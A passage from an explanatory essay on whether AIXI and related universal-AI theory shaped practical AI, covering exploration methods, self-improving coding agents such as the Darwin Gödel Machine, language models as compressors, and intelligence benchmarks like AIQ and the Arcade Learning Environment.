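Kim and Lee then built a computable version of AIQI with context tree weighting and compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the tasks from 2011 (biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid). Given the same running time, AIQI earned more reward on all three, in eight runs of each, because it doesn't have to search before it acts. To keep MC-AIXI-CTW's running time manageable, Kim and Lee had reduced its search. On the grid, it sampled 40 futures per decision, compared with 500 in the 2011 experiments. They note that it can still reach optimal scores with orders of magnitude more computing. The experiment shows that AIQI needs less computing on toy problems, but not whether it could handle anything larger.

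AIQI is also a case of theory following practice. Engineers have used model-free methods since the late 1980s, and these methods dominate practical reinforcement learning. Until AIQI, every established optimal agent in universal AI relied on a model of its environment, and researchers had repeatedly listed finding a model-free one as an open problem.

In the continual-learning paper *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) contrast AIXI, which has unlimited capacity, with real agents, which are always smaller than the world that contains them. They define a goal for such limited agents using Kolmogorov complexity, replace that incomputable quantity with prediction error, and train neural networks on a synthetic task. AIXI helps them state the problem, but their algorithm does not approximate AIXI.

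### Planning, exploration and other offshoots

Several methods by the same group of researchers went further than MC-AIXI-CTW, but most of the key ideas in these methods come from older work on search and compression.

*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced POMCP, a planner for problems in which the agent sees only part of the situation. It was tested on the game Battleship, with about $10^{18}$ states, and on a partially observable Pac-Man, with about $10^{56}$. POMCP resembles the planning half of MC-AIXI-CTW, which Silver and Veness also co-authored. But POMCP is given a simulator of its environment, while MC-AIXI-CTW has to learn how its environment behaves. POMCP therefore doesn't need a prior over possible environments, which is the part that would have come from AIXI. It relies instead on tree search, which was already used in computer Go. POMCP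 became a standard method for planning under uncertainty, and it would probably have been possible without AIXI.

Context trees were later used to encourage exploration in video games. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must get past many traps before earning any points, so an agent that explores at random almost never receives a reward. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) gave their agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. They needed a visit count that treated similar screens as partly familiar, because the same arrangement of pixels rarely appears twice.

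Their solution was to train a context-tree model that gives each screen a probability, and to check how much that probability rises when the model sees the screen once more. Let $\rho$ be the probability before and $\rho'$ the probability after. If both came from ordinary counting, with $\hat N$ visits to this screen out of $\hat n$ in total, then

$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}.$$

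Suppose a screen's probability doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. The formula gives a "pseudo-count" of 0.98, as though the agent had seen the screen about once. If the probability rises only from 0.01 to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is about 99. The bonus is $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, so it is about ten times as large in the first case as in the second.

With the bonus, the agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level consistently. Most previously published agents had scored close to zero and failed to explore most of the rooms. One run with the bonus reached 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

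The context-tree model is linked to universal AI through Veness, Ng and Hutter, who had helped develop the version of the algorithm behind it. For the exploration method, Bellemare and colleagues instead extended a visit-count bonus from 2008 and connected it to older work on curiosity, including Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding an agent for progress in compressing its data. The bonus departs from AIXI by rewarding novelty for its own sake.

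*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced the context trees with a neural network. This was possible because the pseudo-count formula works with any suitable probability model. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies the key contribution of the 2016 work as the connection between curiosity and visit counts, which does not depend on context trees.

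Gated linear networks, which Veness, Tor Lattimore and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, also came out of compression research. Each unit in such a network predicts the final answer and learns from its own errors, so the network needs no backpropagation, the procedure that trains ordinary neural networks by passing errors back through the layers. A unit makes its prediction by mixing the predictions it receives, using weights that depend on the input. The PAQ family of file-compression programs already mixed predictions in much the same way. A gated linear network has no planner and no prior over environments, so AIXI can have contributed little to its design. The networks remain mostly a research subject, and industry still trains with backpropagation.

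Levin tree search takes its central idea from Leonid Levin's universal search of 1973, which runs all possible programs side by side and gives shorter ones more time. Laurent Orseau and colleagues adapted it in 2018 to puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. A trained policy assigns a probability to each sequence of moves, and the search always picks the position with the lowest ratio of depth to probability to examine next. If a solution is $d$ moves deep and has probability $p$, the search finds one after examining at most about $d/p$ positions. For a ten-move solution with a probability of 1 per cent, that is 1,000 positions. Hutter co-authored a 2023 version that uses context models from data compression instead of a neural network. However, Levin's method predates AIXI by 27 years, and the later work belongs to research on puzzle solving.

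### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is often mentioned together with AIXI. He proposed it in 2003 in *Goedel Machines*, while at IDSIA, where Hutter developed AIXI. Unlike AIXI, which never changes its rule for choosing actions, the Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements.

*2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) describes how the Gödel machine would work. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its software, known properties of its environment and the goal it is meant to maximize. A proof searcher systematically generates candidate programs, each paired with a candidate proof. When it finds a valid proof that running the paired program would rewrite the machine in a way that raises its expected success, the machine runs the program. Any such change is optimal in terms of the goal and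 the axioms, although Gödel's theorems imply that some useful changes may have no proof.

The Gödel machine and AIXI have some common origins, because the Gödel machine's proof searcher can use a variant of Levin's 1973 search. Hutter had also published an algorithm in 2002 that looks for provably correct programs and runs the fastest. But Schmidhuber's interest in self-improvement was separate and older. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) traces it to his diploma thesis, written 13 years before AIXI. This is Schmidhuber's account of his own priority, but the date of the thesis does not depend on anyone's memory.

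Nobody has found a practical way to prove that a change to a complex AI system will help. For example, an extra testing tool may confuse a coding agent's model, even if it seems certain to help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces proof with experiment. Its system begins with one simple coding agent, made of a fixed language model and Python code that tells the model how to work. The agent studies its own failures on programming tests, proposes a new feature and edits its code to add it. The system tests the altered agent, keeps it in an archive if it can still edit code, and picks another agent from the archive to modify. Weak agents stay eligible because a change that lowers the score at first may make a later improvement possible.

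Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On the full Polyglot test, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents gave themselves better editing tools and started making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best. The gains partly carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the search, the original agent solved 19 per cent of a set of SWE-bench problems and the improved one solved 59.5 per cent. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

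The system could not change its language model or the rules for choosing which agent to modify next. It also relied on the assumption that an agent that improves on programming tests gets better at improving itself.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project carried out partly at Meta, removed some of these restrictions by letting the system edit its own improvement procedure as well. The system did about as well as its predecessor on programming and could also learn other tasks. Its accuracy in predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from zero to 71 per cent, although it started at zero partly because the initial agent failed to answer in the required format. An existing hand-built reviewer scored 63 per cent. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers adapted by hand scored 59 per cent, which was not significantly different from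 the new system's 71 per cent. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

Two other successors change how the search uses its archive. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, developed in 2025 at KAUST, the Saudi university where Schmidhuber also works, selects agents by how well their descendants perform, since a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's inventors proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the descendants' performance perfectly would be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine. The system can only estimate that performance, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the result as an approximation to the ideal. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent compares its failures across several tasks,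 or its own attempt with that of an agent from another branch of the archive, before changing its code.

| System | Language model in the tests | Polyglot score at the start | Polyglot score of the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents (2026) | Same settings as the Darwin Gödel Machine | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine (2026) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.8% | 93.3% |

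Much of the difference between the last row and the others comes from the newer model, which started at 50.8 per cent. The gains within each row are better evidence of what the self-editing achieved.

The Gödel machine had a documented influence on these systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say they set out to realize it, and they kept its goal of a program that improves its own code. They dropped the proof search that gave the original its guarantee, and the arrival of capable language models made the new version work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) likewise says that no feasible Gödel machine existed until such models could act as agents. The connection to AIXI is much weaker. *Hyperagents* cites a 2003 work by Hutter among early models of self-modifying agents, but this shows shared vocabulary at most. None of these systems uses AIXI's prior or its planning rule.

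### Deployments and patents

There is no documented case of a company or government using an AIXI approximation in its operations. The closest connection to a government is that *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) lists Ng at both the Australian National University and Medicare Australia, then the agency that paid the country's public health benefits. This affiliation does not show that the agency ever ran the paper's program.

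Companies have taken part in related research. Google DeepMind produced the Montezuma's Revenge agent, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, and Meta hosted the work on hyperagents. The reported results from all three projects are on games or benchmarks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues state that they did not deploy their agents in real software development.

This negative finding is based on research papers and surveys, not on a search of patent databases, government contracts or company filings. Someone may therefore have patented an AIXI approximation, or used one without publishing the fact. The published record is consistent with the view of Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, that the theory is arguably not the main driver of modern AI.

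## Do large language models owe anything to the theory?

Some of the people who developed universal AI see their theory at work in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. AIXI is a universal predictor with planning added. A language model is also a predictor, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers then turn the model into an assistant or agent by adding reinforcement learning and, in some systems, search.

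Legg himself connected language models to the theory in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. Patel recalled that Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis had proposed measuring intelligence with a compression test, in which a machine fills in words in a text. Language models learn in much the same way, and Patel asked whether the idea had seemed especially promising at the time. Legg said it had, and called what has happened since "actually very aligned with what I wrote about in my thesis". He thinks that building a very good sequence predictor solves much of the problem of building a general agent, and that adding search and a reward signal can solve the rest.

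Legg was describing a match between the theory and later events, which is not by itself evidence of influence.

### Prediction and compression

The comparison relies on prediction and compression being two forms of the same task. If a predictor gives a symbol probability $p$, storing that symbol takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. Suppose a text begins "the cat sat on the" and continues with "mat". Storing "mat" takes one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, three bits if the probability was 1/8, and ten bits if it was 1/1,024.

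Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, comes within about two bits of this ideal for a whole text. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains it by encoding the word "AIXI". The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first letter a share equal to its probability. "A" has a probability of 0.45, so it gets the part from 0 to 0.45. The coder then divides that part the same way for the second letter. "I" has a probability of 0.6 and gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. After the fourth letter, the coder writes down a seven-bit binary number that identifies the remaining interval. Likely letters leave a wide interval, which takes few digits to identify. A decoder with the same model can retrace the steps and recover the word.

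Developers train a language model by adjusting it to lower the average of $-\log_2 p$ over a very large body of text. This average is also the number of bits per token needed to store the text with the model, so training makes the model a better compressor even if nobody uses it as one. A compressor can also serve as a predictor. If adding a certain letter to a file makes the compressed version three bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that letter a probability of $2^{-3}$, or 1/8.

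Solomonoff induction is the extreme case of the equivalence between prediction and compression. A perfect compressor would replace each text with the shortest program that prints it, and the corresponding predictor is essentially Solomonoff's. But the equivalence needs only Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory and a coding method, so a developer can train a language model and think of it as a compressor without using Solomonoff's work, let alone AIXI.

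### What language models can compress

Delétang and colleagues, a team mostly at Google DeepMind that included Hutter and Veness, tested how far this ability extends beyond text. They gave the raw bytes of greyscale image patches and recorded speech to Chinchilla, a model DeepMind had trained mainly on text. The table shows compressed size as a percentage of original size, excluding the size of the compressor. Every method worked on blocks of 2,048 bytes.

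| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 48.1 | 68.6 | 38.5 |
| PNG (for images) | 80.6 | 61.7 | 37.6 |
| FLAC (for audio) | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 |
| Small network that had seen only Wikipedia (3.2 million parameters) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

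Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. (The paper's abstract gives it better figures, 43.4 and 16.4 per cent, but a 2026 review by some of the same researchers repeats the ones in the table.) The small network more than doubled the size of both the images and the speech. The large models evidently learn the patterns of unfamiliar data from the earlier bytes in each block, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. Solomonoff's predictor would adapt in this way to any computable source, which is why the result interested a team with a deep background in universal AI.

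The result depends on ignoring the size of the model. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the test files were one gigabyte. Kolmogorov complexity includes the size of the whole program, so by that standard Chinchilla made the files about 140 times larger. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, tested much smaller models. Some of these, with up to 20 million parameters, beat the standard compressors even when the model's size was counted, but only on kinds of data they had been trained on.

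Large models do not always compress unfamiliar data well either. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) applies the same method to a wider range of recordings, and FLAC compresses better in nearly every case. FLAC shrinks 8-bit recordings from the Birdvox collection about sixfold, compared with about fourfold for the language model. Increasing the model's size from 7 to 13 billion parameters helped little and often made compression worse.

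### Compression and benchmark scores

The belief that compressing well amounts to being intelligent is older than AIXI, but Hutter is one of its best-known advocates. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cited his work and tested the belief in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They measured how many bits per character 31 public language models needed to store recent web pages, code and mathematics papers. They compared the results with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning.

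The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each of the three areas. It is negative because better compressors need fewer bits. A straight line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of about three percentage points, although the models came from different organizations and some had different architectures.

The correlation was much weaker when the text didn't match the skill, for example when Huang and colleagues compared the compression of code with scores on general knowledge. They also left the Qwen models out of the mathematics calculation because those models' training data apparently included some of the test questions. They studied only base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

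Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding comparison with newer models and found no clear linear relationship. They found a strong correlation (−0.956) between bits per character and the logarithm of the score when they used tests covering more programming languages and more kinds of task. They suspect that Huang and colleagues had seen only the end of this curve, where it looks almost straight.

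Both studies support a close relationship between compression and ability in language models. But larger models trained on more data usually predict text better and answer more questions correctly, so the correlation alone doesn't show that compression produces the ability. It is also weak evidence that the theory influenced language models. Hutter's ideas are a documented motivation for the study by Huang and colleagues, but other teams had already built the 31 models.

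### Teaching networks to imitate Solomonoff

In one experiment the theory did determine how researchers trained neural networks. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to teach Solomonoff induction to ordinary networks by choosing the right training data. Their starting point was a simple way to draw samples from Solomonoff's prior:

1. Flip a fair coin for each bit of a program.
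2. Run the program on a universal machine and record what it prints.
3. Train the network to predict each symbol of the output from the symbols before it.

Each extra coin flip halves a program's chance of coming up, so programs appear exactly in proportion to Solomonoff's weights. To predict the outputs as well as possible, a network must therefore learn to favour short programs to the same degree. With unlimited data, unlimited running time for the programs and a network large enough to represent the answer, its predictions would converge to Solomonoff's.

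Grau-Moya and colleagues had to limit the length and running time of the programs. Most random programs print nothing of interest, so they chose instructions with a simple statistical model, which raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137. They proved that the resulting prior is still universal, because changing the odds this way is equivalent to switching to another reference machine.

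Larger networks did better, and what they learned from random programs helped them on other tasks. In a separate test, the team trained networks on data for which context tree weighting, the algorithm that MC-AIXI-CTW uses to predict, is the best possible method. Large networks matched it. But transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, failed badly on test sequences four times as long as those in training, a problem context tree weighting does not have.

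The networks that learned from random programs count as direct descendants of Solomonoff induction because their training data come from an approximation of Solomonoff's prior. They only predict, so they use none of AIXI's planning. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) continues this research by examining how robust such predictors are. Commercial language models learn mainly from text that people wrote, so the experiment is not evidence about those models' origins.

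### Pretraining as approximate Solomonoff induction

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), a review that Hutter co-wrote, extends the argument to ordinary language models. For example, suppose a network trains on many sequences of coin flips, each from a coin with a different bias. The network's parameters are the same for every coin, so it can predict well only by estimating the bias from the flips so far. The Bayesian predictor achieves the lowest possible average loss. It averages over every possible bias, weighting each by how well it fits those flips. If all biases are equally likely beforehand and seven of the first ten flips are heads, it gives another head a probability of 8/12. In experiments, trained networks matched the Bayesian predictions, and their internal states tracked the numbers of heads and tails.

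Text on the internet comes from many different processes, such as writing novels, programming and doing arithmetic. A model trained on all of it has to infer from the start of a document which process is producing it. The more varied the processes, the closer the model comes to a predictor that considers every computable source. Genewein and colleagues consider this arguably the theory's strongest justification for training language models on huge and varied collections of text.

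They also acknowledge a large gap between the models and the ideal, and divide a language model's loss into three parts. The first is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The second is the extra loss that Solomonoff's predictor would have while it was still identifying the source. The third is the difference in loss between Solomonoff's predictor and the network, which nobody can calculate for internet text because Solomonoff's predictor is incomputable. Human writing also doesn't cover the output of every program, and the theory gives no guarantee for data unlike the training data. In one study the review describes, leading language models systematically violated a condition that a Bayesian predictor must satisfy.

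Other researchers disagree about whether the comparison is apt. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues formally that it is. The title of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states the opposing position. This dispute has little bearing on the question of influence, because Solomonoff's predictor can learn any computable source, and any other method that learns the same source will end up agreeing with it, whether or not the theory influenced that method.

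The comparison is weaker for planning. AIXI uses its model to examine possible futures before every action, whereas reinforcement learning changes a language model so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. AIXI and language models can also treat their own actions differently. Suppose a model learns the Tiger task from recordings of experts who already know where the tiger is. In these recordings, experts open the left door only if the gold is behind it. A model that imitates them may choose the left door by chance and then treat its own choice as evidence that the gold is there. Researchers call this error a causal delusion. AIXI avoids it because its equation treats actions as inputs to the environment and counts only the environment's responses as evidence. Genewein and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as a practical attempt to correct the mismatch between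 predicting and acting, and consider a principled solution an open problem.

Theorists have meanwhile brought AIXI closer to how such systems work. Elliot Catt and colleagues developed Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own future actions, so it only has to choose its next action instead of searching through every plan as AIXI does. They proved that its expected performance approaches AIXI's over time. As with AIQI, the theory moved towards methods that engineers already used.

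The review doesn't credit the theory with leading the development of large language models. Genewein and colleagues write that for decades people often deemed Solomonoff induction "too idealized to inform practice". In their view, it is now a guide for understanding and scaling models that already work.

### The ancestry of GPT

Next-symbol prediction has a long history outside universal AI. Shannon, the founder of information theory, was already treating written English as a sequence to predict in 1948. In 1951 he had people guess a text letter by letter and used their guesses to estimate how many bits each letter carries. In 1994, six years before AIXI, Schmidhuber and Stefan Heil combined arithmetic coding with a neural network that predicted text.

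Yoshua Bengio began working on neural networks for language in 2000, the year Hutter introduced AIXI. According to Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Bengio's models turned words into vectors that captured their meaning and used those vectors to predict the next word. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer for machine translation. In 2018, OpenAI published GPT, a transformer trained to predict the next token. None of these steps requires a prior over programs or a theory of optimal action.

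GPT came from OpenAI, which also suggests that the theory did not point clearly to next-word prediction. If it had, DeepMind, which Legg co-founded in 2010, would have been the obvious place for the breakthrough. DeepMind's best-known early systems played games. When Patel asked in 2023 about its newer models, Legg said the company was scaling and training them in roughly the same way as many others in the field, with some techniques of its own.

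### What guided Ilya Sutskever

The best-documented connection between universal AI and GPT is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist. He worked on text prediction well before OpenAI existed. As a doctoral student, he showed University of Toronto Magazine a neural network that continued a text in the style of Wikipedia, and called it his most exciting research project yet. The output was gibberish, but its grammar and punctuation were mostly correct.

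*Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Martens and Hinton, 2011) describes a network that predicted the next character of a text. After five days of training on eight graphics processors, the network outperformed the best previous single method. The paper's stated goal was to demonstrate a new optimizer, a procedure for adjusting a network's parameters during training. It justifies the task first by two practical uses, compressing files and helping people with disabilities to use computers. It then adds, "more speculatively", that compressing text as far as possible would require an understanding equivalent to intelligence, and cites Hutter for this.

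The citation shows that Sutskever knew Hutter's argument seven years before GPT and thought it worth mentioning, and neither Hutter nor Legg was a co-author. It doesn't quite show that the argument motivated the work, because the paper presents it as a speculative reason to value the task, and no record shows that it led the team to choose that task. The argument is also about compression, an idea Hutter took from earlier work, and has nothing to do with AIXI's planning.

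Sutskever returned to the subject in "An Observation on Generalization", a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports that he presented an idea from 2016 because he could not discuss OpenAI's current technical work. He said the 2016 results had strongly affected how he thought about unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data without being told the right answers.

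*On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"* includes a transcript of his argument, which starts with two files, a large unlabeled archive and the data for a task somebody cares about. Suppose, for illustration, that the archive compresses to 1,000 megabytes, the task data to 10, and the two together to 1,004. The six megabytes saved are structure that the files share, and they measure how much the archive helps with the task. A better compressor finds more of this structure. The ideal compressor would find the shortest program that produces the data, whose length is the data's Kolmogorov complexity. That program is at most as long as any other compressor's output plus that compressor's own code. Sutskever suggested that training a large neural network resembles a search over small programs, and that larger networks therefore come closer to the ideal.

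This is close to the reasoning behind Solomonoff induction, but in the prepared talk Sutskever credited Kolmogorov and did not mention Solomonoff or Hutter. He also said the theory isn't needed to explain GPT, since one can just say that the model learns which text tends to follow which. As a more direct test, he cited image GPT, a 2020 project in which OpenAI trained a similar model to predict the next pixel of small images. He called it an expensive proof of concept. The model reached 99 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition test, and came close to the best unsupervised methods of the time on the harder ImageNet.

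The talk is good evidence that ideas about compression shaped how Sutskever understood his work, but weaker evidence that they shaped OpenAI's decisions. He gave this account years later, after GPT had succeeded, and did not say that the company built GPT because of the theory. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview recorded before the Covid pandemic, he traced his confidence in deep networks to training results from 2010 and 2011.

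*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) documents its motivation much more clearly. It describes a small research system, a neural network that solves visual puzzles, and says the original inspiration was the Hutter Prize, a contest for compressing a file of Wikipedia text. The network was an attempt to approximate the best possible compressor.

The origin of a reading list that circulates online under Sutskever's name is too uncertain for the list to count as evidence here, though it is sometimes cited because it supposedly includes Legg's thesis. Even a genuine list would show what Sutskever recommended to others, not what led him to GPT. A Manning book that works through the list has a chapter on compression, with sections on Kolmogorov complexity and on choosing the model that gives the shortest description of the data. The same chapter describes a 2017 experiment that is a more likely step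 towards GPT. Sutskever and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found that one of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative. This gave them evidence from their own laboratory that predicting text can teach a network something about the text's meaning.

On present evidence, GPT's only connection to AIXI itself is a resemblance, and its connection to the wider ideas about compression that Hutter promoted is a shared vocabulary, mainly due to Sutskever. Without universal AI, language models would probably have developed in much the same way and at about the same time, since their methods came from elsewhere and Sutskever could have taken the compression argument directly from Kolmogorov. The clearest losses would have been DeepMind's experiments with random programs and part of the current explanation of why next-word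 prediction works well.

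## Has the universal intelligence measure changed how AI is tested?

Legg and Hutter proposed the universal intelligence measure as a definition and left building a test for later. Researchers have since built prototype tests. AI companies now compete on benchmarks that use human-designed tasks and compare machines with people. These benchmarks share with the measure mainly the idea that intelligence means doing well at many different things.

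### Sampling random programs

Legg took up the unfinished work himself. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, introduced the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. Since the exact score is incomputable, AIQ estimates it by sampling. A computer picks the bits of a program at random until the program ends, runs the program as an environment, and adds up the reward that the agent earns there. After $N$ programs, the agent's score is its average:

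$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}$$

Here $\hat{V}^{\pi}_{p_i}$ is the total reward of agent $\pi$ in one trial with program $p_i$. The formula needs no weights because random sampling already draws shorter programs more often, as in the later experiments that trained networks on random programs. Sampling also takes much less computing than the older C-Test, which had to run over 2 trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

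Legg and Veness chose BF as their reference machine. BF is a programming language with only eight symbols, in which any sequence of symbols is a valid program. They added an instruction that produces random symbols, so that environments could be unpredictable. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's actions and writes a reward between −100 and +100, followed by an observation. Because some programs never stop, the test discards any that takes more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. About 90 per cent stay within that limit. Every program runs twice, the second time with gains and losses swapped, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

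Legg and Veness tested six agents. One acted at random, and another, called Freq, tracked the average reward for each action but ignored its observations. Three used versions of Q-learning, a standard method from 1989 that estimates the value of each action in each situation. The last was MC-AIXI-CTW, the AIXI approximation. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the scores rose in that order, with MC-AIXI-CTW scoring highest. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI-CTW ranked lower because its model learns slowly, but the order of the other agents didn't change. Changing the size of BF's memory or the format of the observations didn't alter the general pattern.

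Legg and Veness considered this a success because the agents ranked in the order they expected, though they acknowledged that no experiment can prove a test of intelligence correct. The check was fairly lenient, since Veness had co-invented the winning agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, and Hutter and Legg had invented the runner-up, a version of Q-learning that adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI-CTW also favours simple explanations, much as the test favours simple environments. All the results came from one reference machine and close variants of it, which Legg and Veness counted as a single data point. They expected a machine resembling the programming language Lisp to reward skill with lists, and one resembling Prolog to reward skill with logical rules.

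AIQ's inventors derived it from the measure's formula and kept the weighting by program length. But it is a prototype for small learning programs, and none of the later benchmarks described below uses it.

### People against a simple algorithm

The anYnt project in Valencia was more ambitious, because it aimed to put people, animals and machines on one scale. In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis supervised by the C-Test's inventor José Hernández-Orallo, Insa Cabrera (2011) explained why existing tests were inadequate. Designers adjust their algorithms to the tasks they expect to be tested on, so scores can rise without any gain in general intelligence. IQ tests assume human knowledge and skills, and fairly simple specialised programs can already do well on them.

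Insa Cabrera wanted the prototype test to give coherent results for a standard algorithm. When people and the algorithm both took the test, the difference in their scores should also match the real difference in their intelligence. The algorithm was Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values. The environments had three, six or nine states with random connections between them. The rewarding and punishing states changed along a fixed path, which the subject had to work out from experience. The researchers estimated each environment's complexity by compressing a description of it with gzip.

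Legg and Veness report that people did no better than Q-learning. This is a serious problem for the test's validity, because people can learn languages, trades and games, while the algorithm could do only tasks like those in the test. Legg and Veness suspected that the environments' simple random patterns suited algorithms better than people. They also objected that the environments did not come from a universal machine, so the prototype departed from the measure.

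That objection only partly defends the measure, because Legg and Veness never gave AIQ to people, so AIQ hasn't passed the check that anYnt failed. It's also unclear whether a test faithful to the measure would rank people higher. Legg and Hutter themselves wondered whether some learning algorithms might outscore people. If so, a low human score could be correct by the measure's standard, but few people would then accept the measure as a standard for general intelligence. Insa Cabrera's suggestions for the project included controlling complexity better and adding social behaviour.

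Insa Cabrera lists both universal intelligence and the older C-Test among the precedents for the anYnt testing project. Hernández-Orallo would probably have continued his work on the C-Test even without Legg and Hutter's formula.

### Atari games and DeepMind

Games had a much larger effect on the field. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presented software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console. The program takes the screen image as input, chooses among 18 joystick actions and receives the change in the game's score as its reward. The researchers tuned their learning programs on five games and then tested them on 50 others. The programs beat simple baselines, such as choosing random actions, in 40 of the 55 games.

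The paper's introduction cites Hutter's 2005 book, Legg's 2008 thesis and a 1997 work by Stuart Russell as theoretical frameworks for what it calls "big" artificial intelligence. It also cites three competitions and research on lifelong learning. One of the competitions, General Game Playing, is for programs that must play unfamiliar games and was described in a 2005 article. The measure is thus one of several efforts the paper lists towards the same goal.

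The platform's design had other sources. Bellemare and colleagues wanted games that were varied, resembled situations an agent might face in practice, and were made by an independent party, so that experimenters could not choose tasks to suit their methods. They did not draw games at random from a space of programs or give simple games more weight. Naddaf had also developed several of the learning programs' methods in earlier work on Atari games (2010). Veness, a co-author, certainly knew the theory and was attached to it (his e-mail address on a later Atari paper begins with "aixi"), but there is no record that it shaped the platform. The evidence supports a grade of "shared vocabulary".

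DeepMind made the Arcade Learning Environment famous in 2015 with a paper in *Nature*. The team's deep Q-network, which combined Q-learning with a neural network, learned 49 games from the pixels and the score alone, using one algorithm and one set of settings. The paper cites Legg and Hutter's 2007 article when stating the team's aim of creating a single algorithm that could develop a wide range of competencies, which it calls "a central goal of general artificial intelligence". The same sentence cites General Game Playing as one of the earlier efforts that had not reached this goal. For the games themselves, the paper cites the Arcade Learning Environment.

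The citation therefore shows where the team placed its goal, but not why it chose Atari or how it designed the network. Legg was a co-author, so the citation was likely to appear anyway. The paper's statement of contributions is better evidence, because it lists Legg and Veness among ten people who conceptualized the problem and the technical framework. Both knew the measure well, and it may well have influenced what they thought worth attempting, but they recorded no choice that depended on it. The team judged its network against a professional human games tester, a comparison that is not part of the formula. This link's grade is also shared vocabulary, since conceptual use is plausible but undocumented.

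As hundreds of papers used the platform, its claim to measure breadth weakened. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) found in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that researchers often tuned their settings on the entire collection of games, sometimes separately for each game, instead of keeping some back for the final test. The original games were also fully predictable, so an agent could score well by memorizing a sequence of moves. Machado and colleagues added random repetition of the previous action to prevent this. A test can contain many tasks and still fail to measure generality if developers know all of them beforehand. The universal intelligence measure avoids this problem by including every computable environment, but that also makes it impossible to run.

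### Chollet's objection and ARC-AGI

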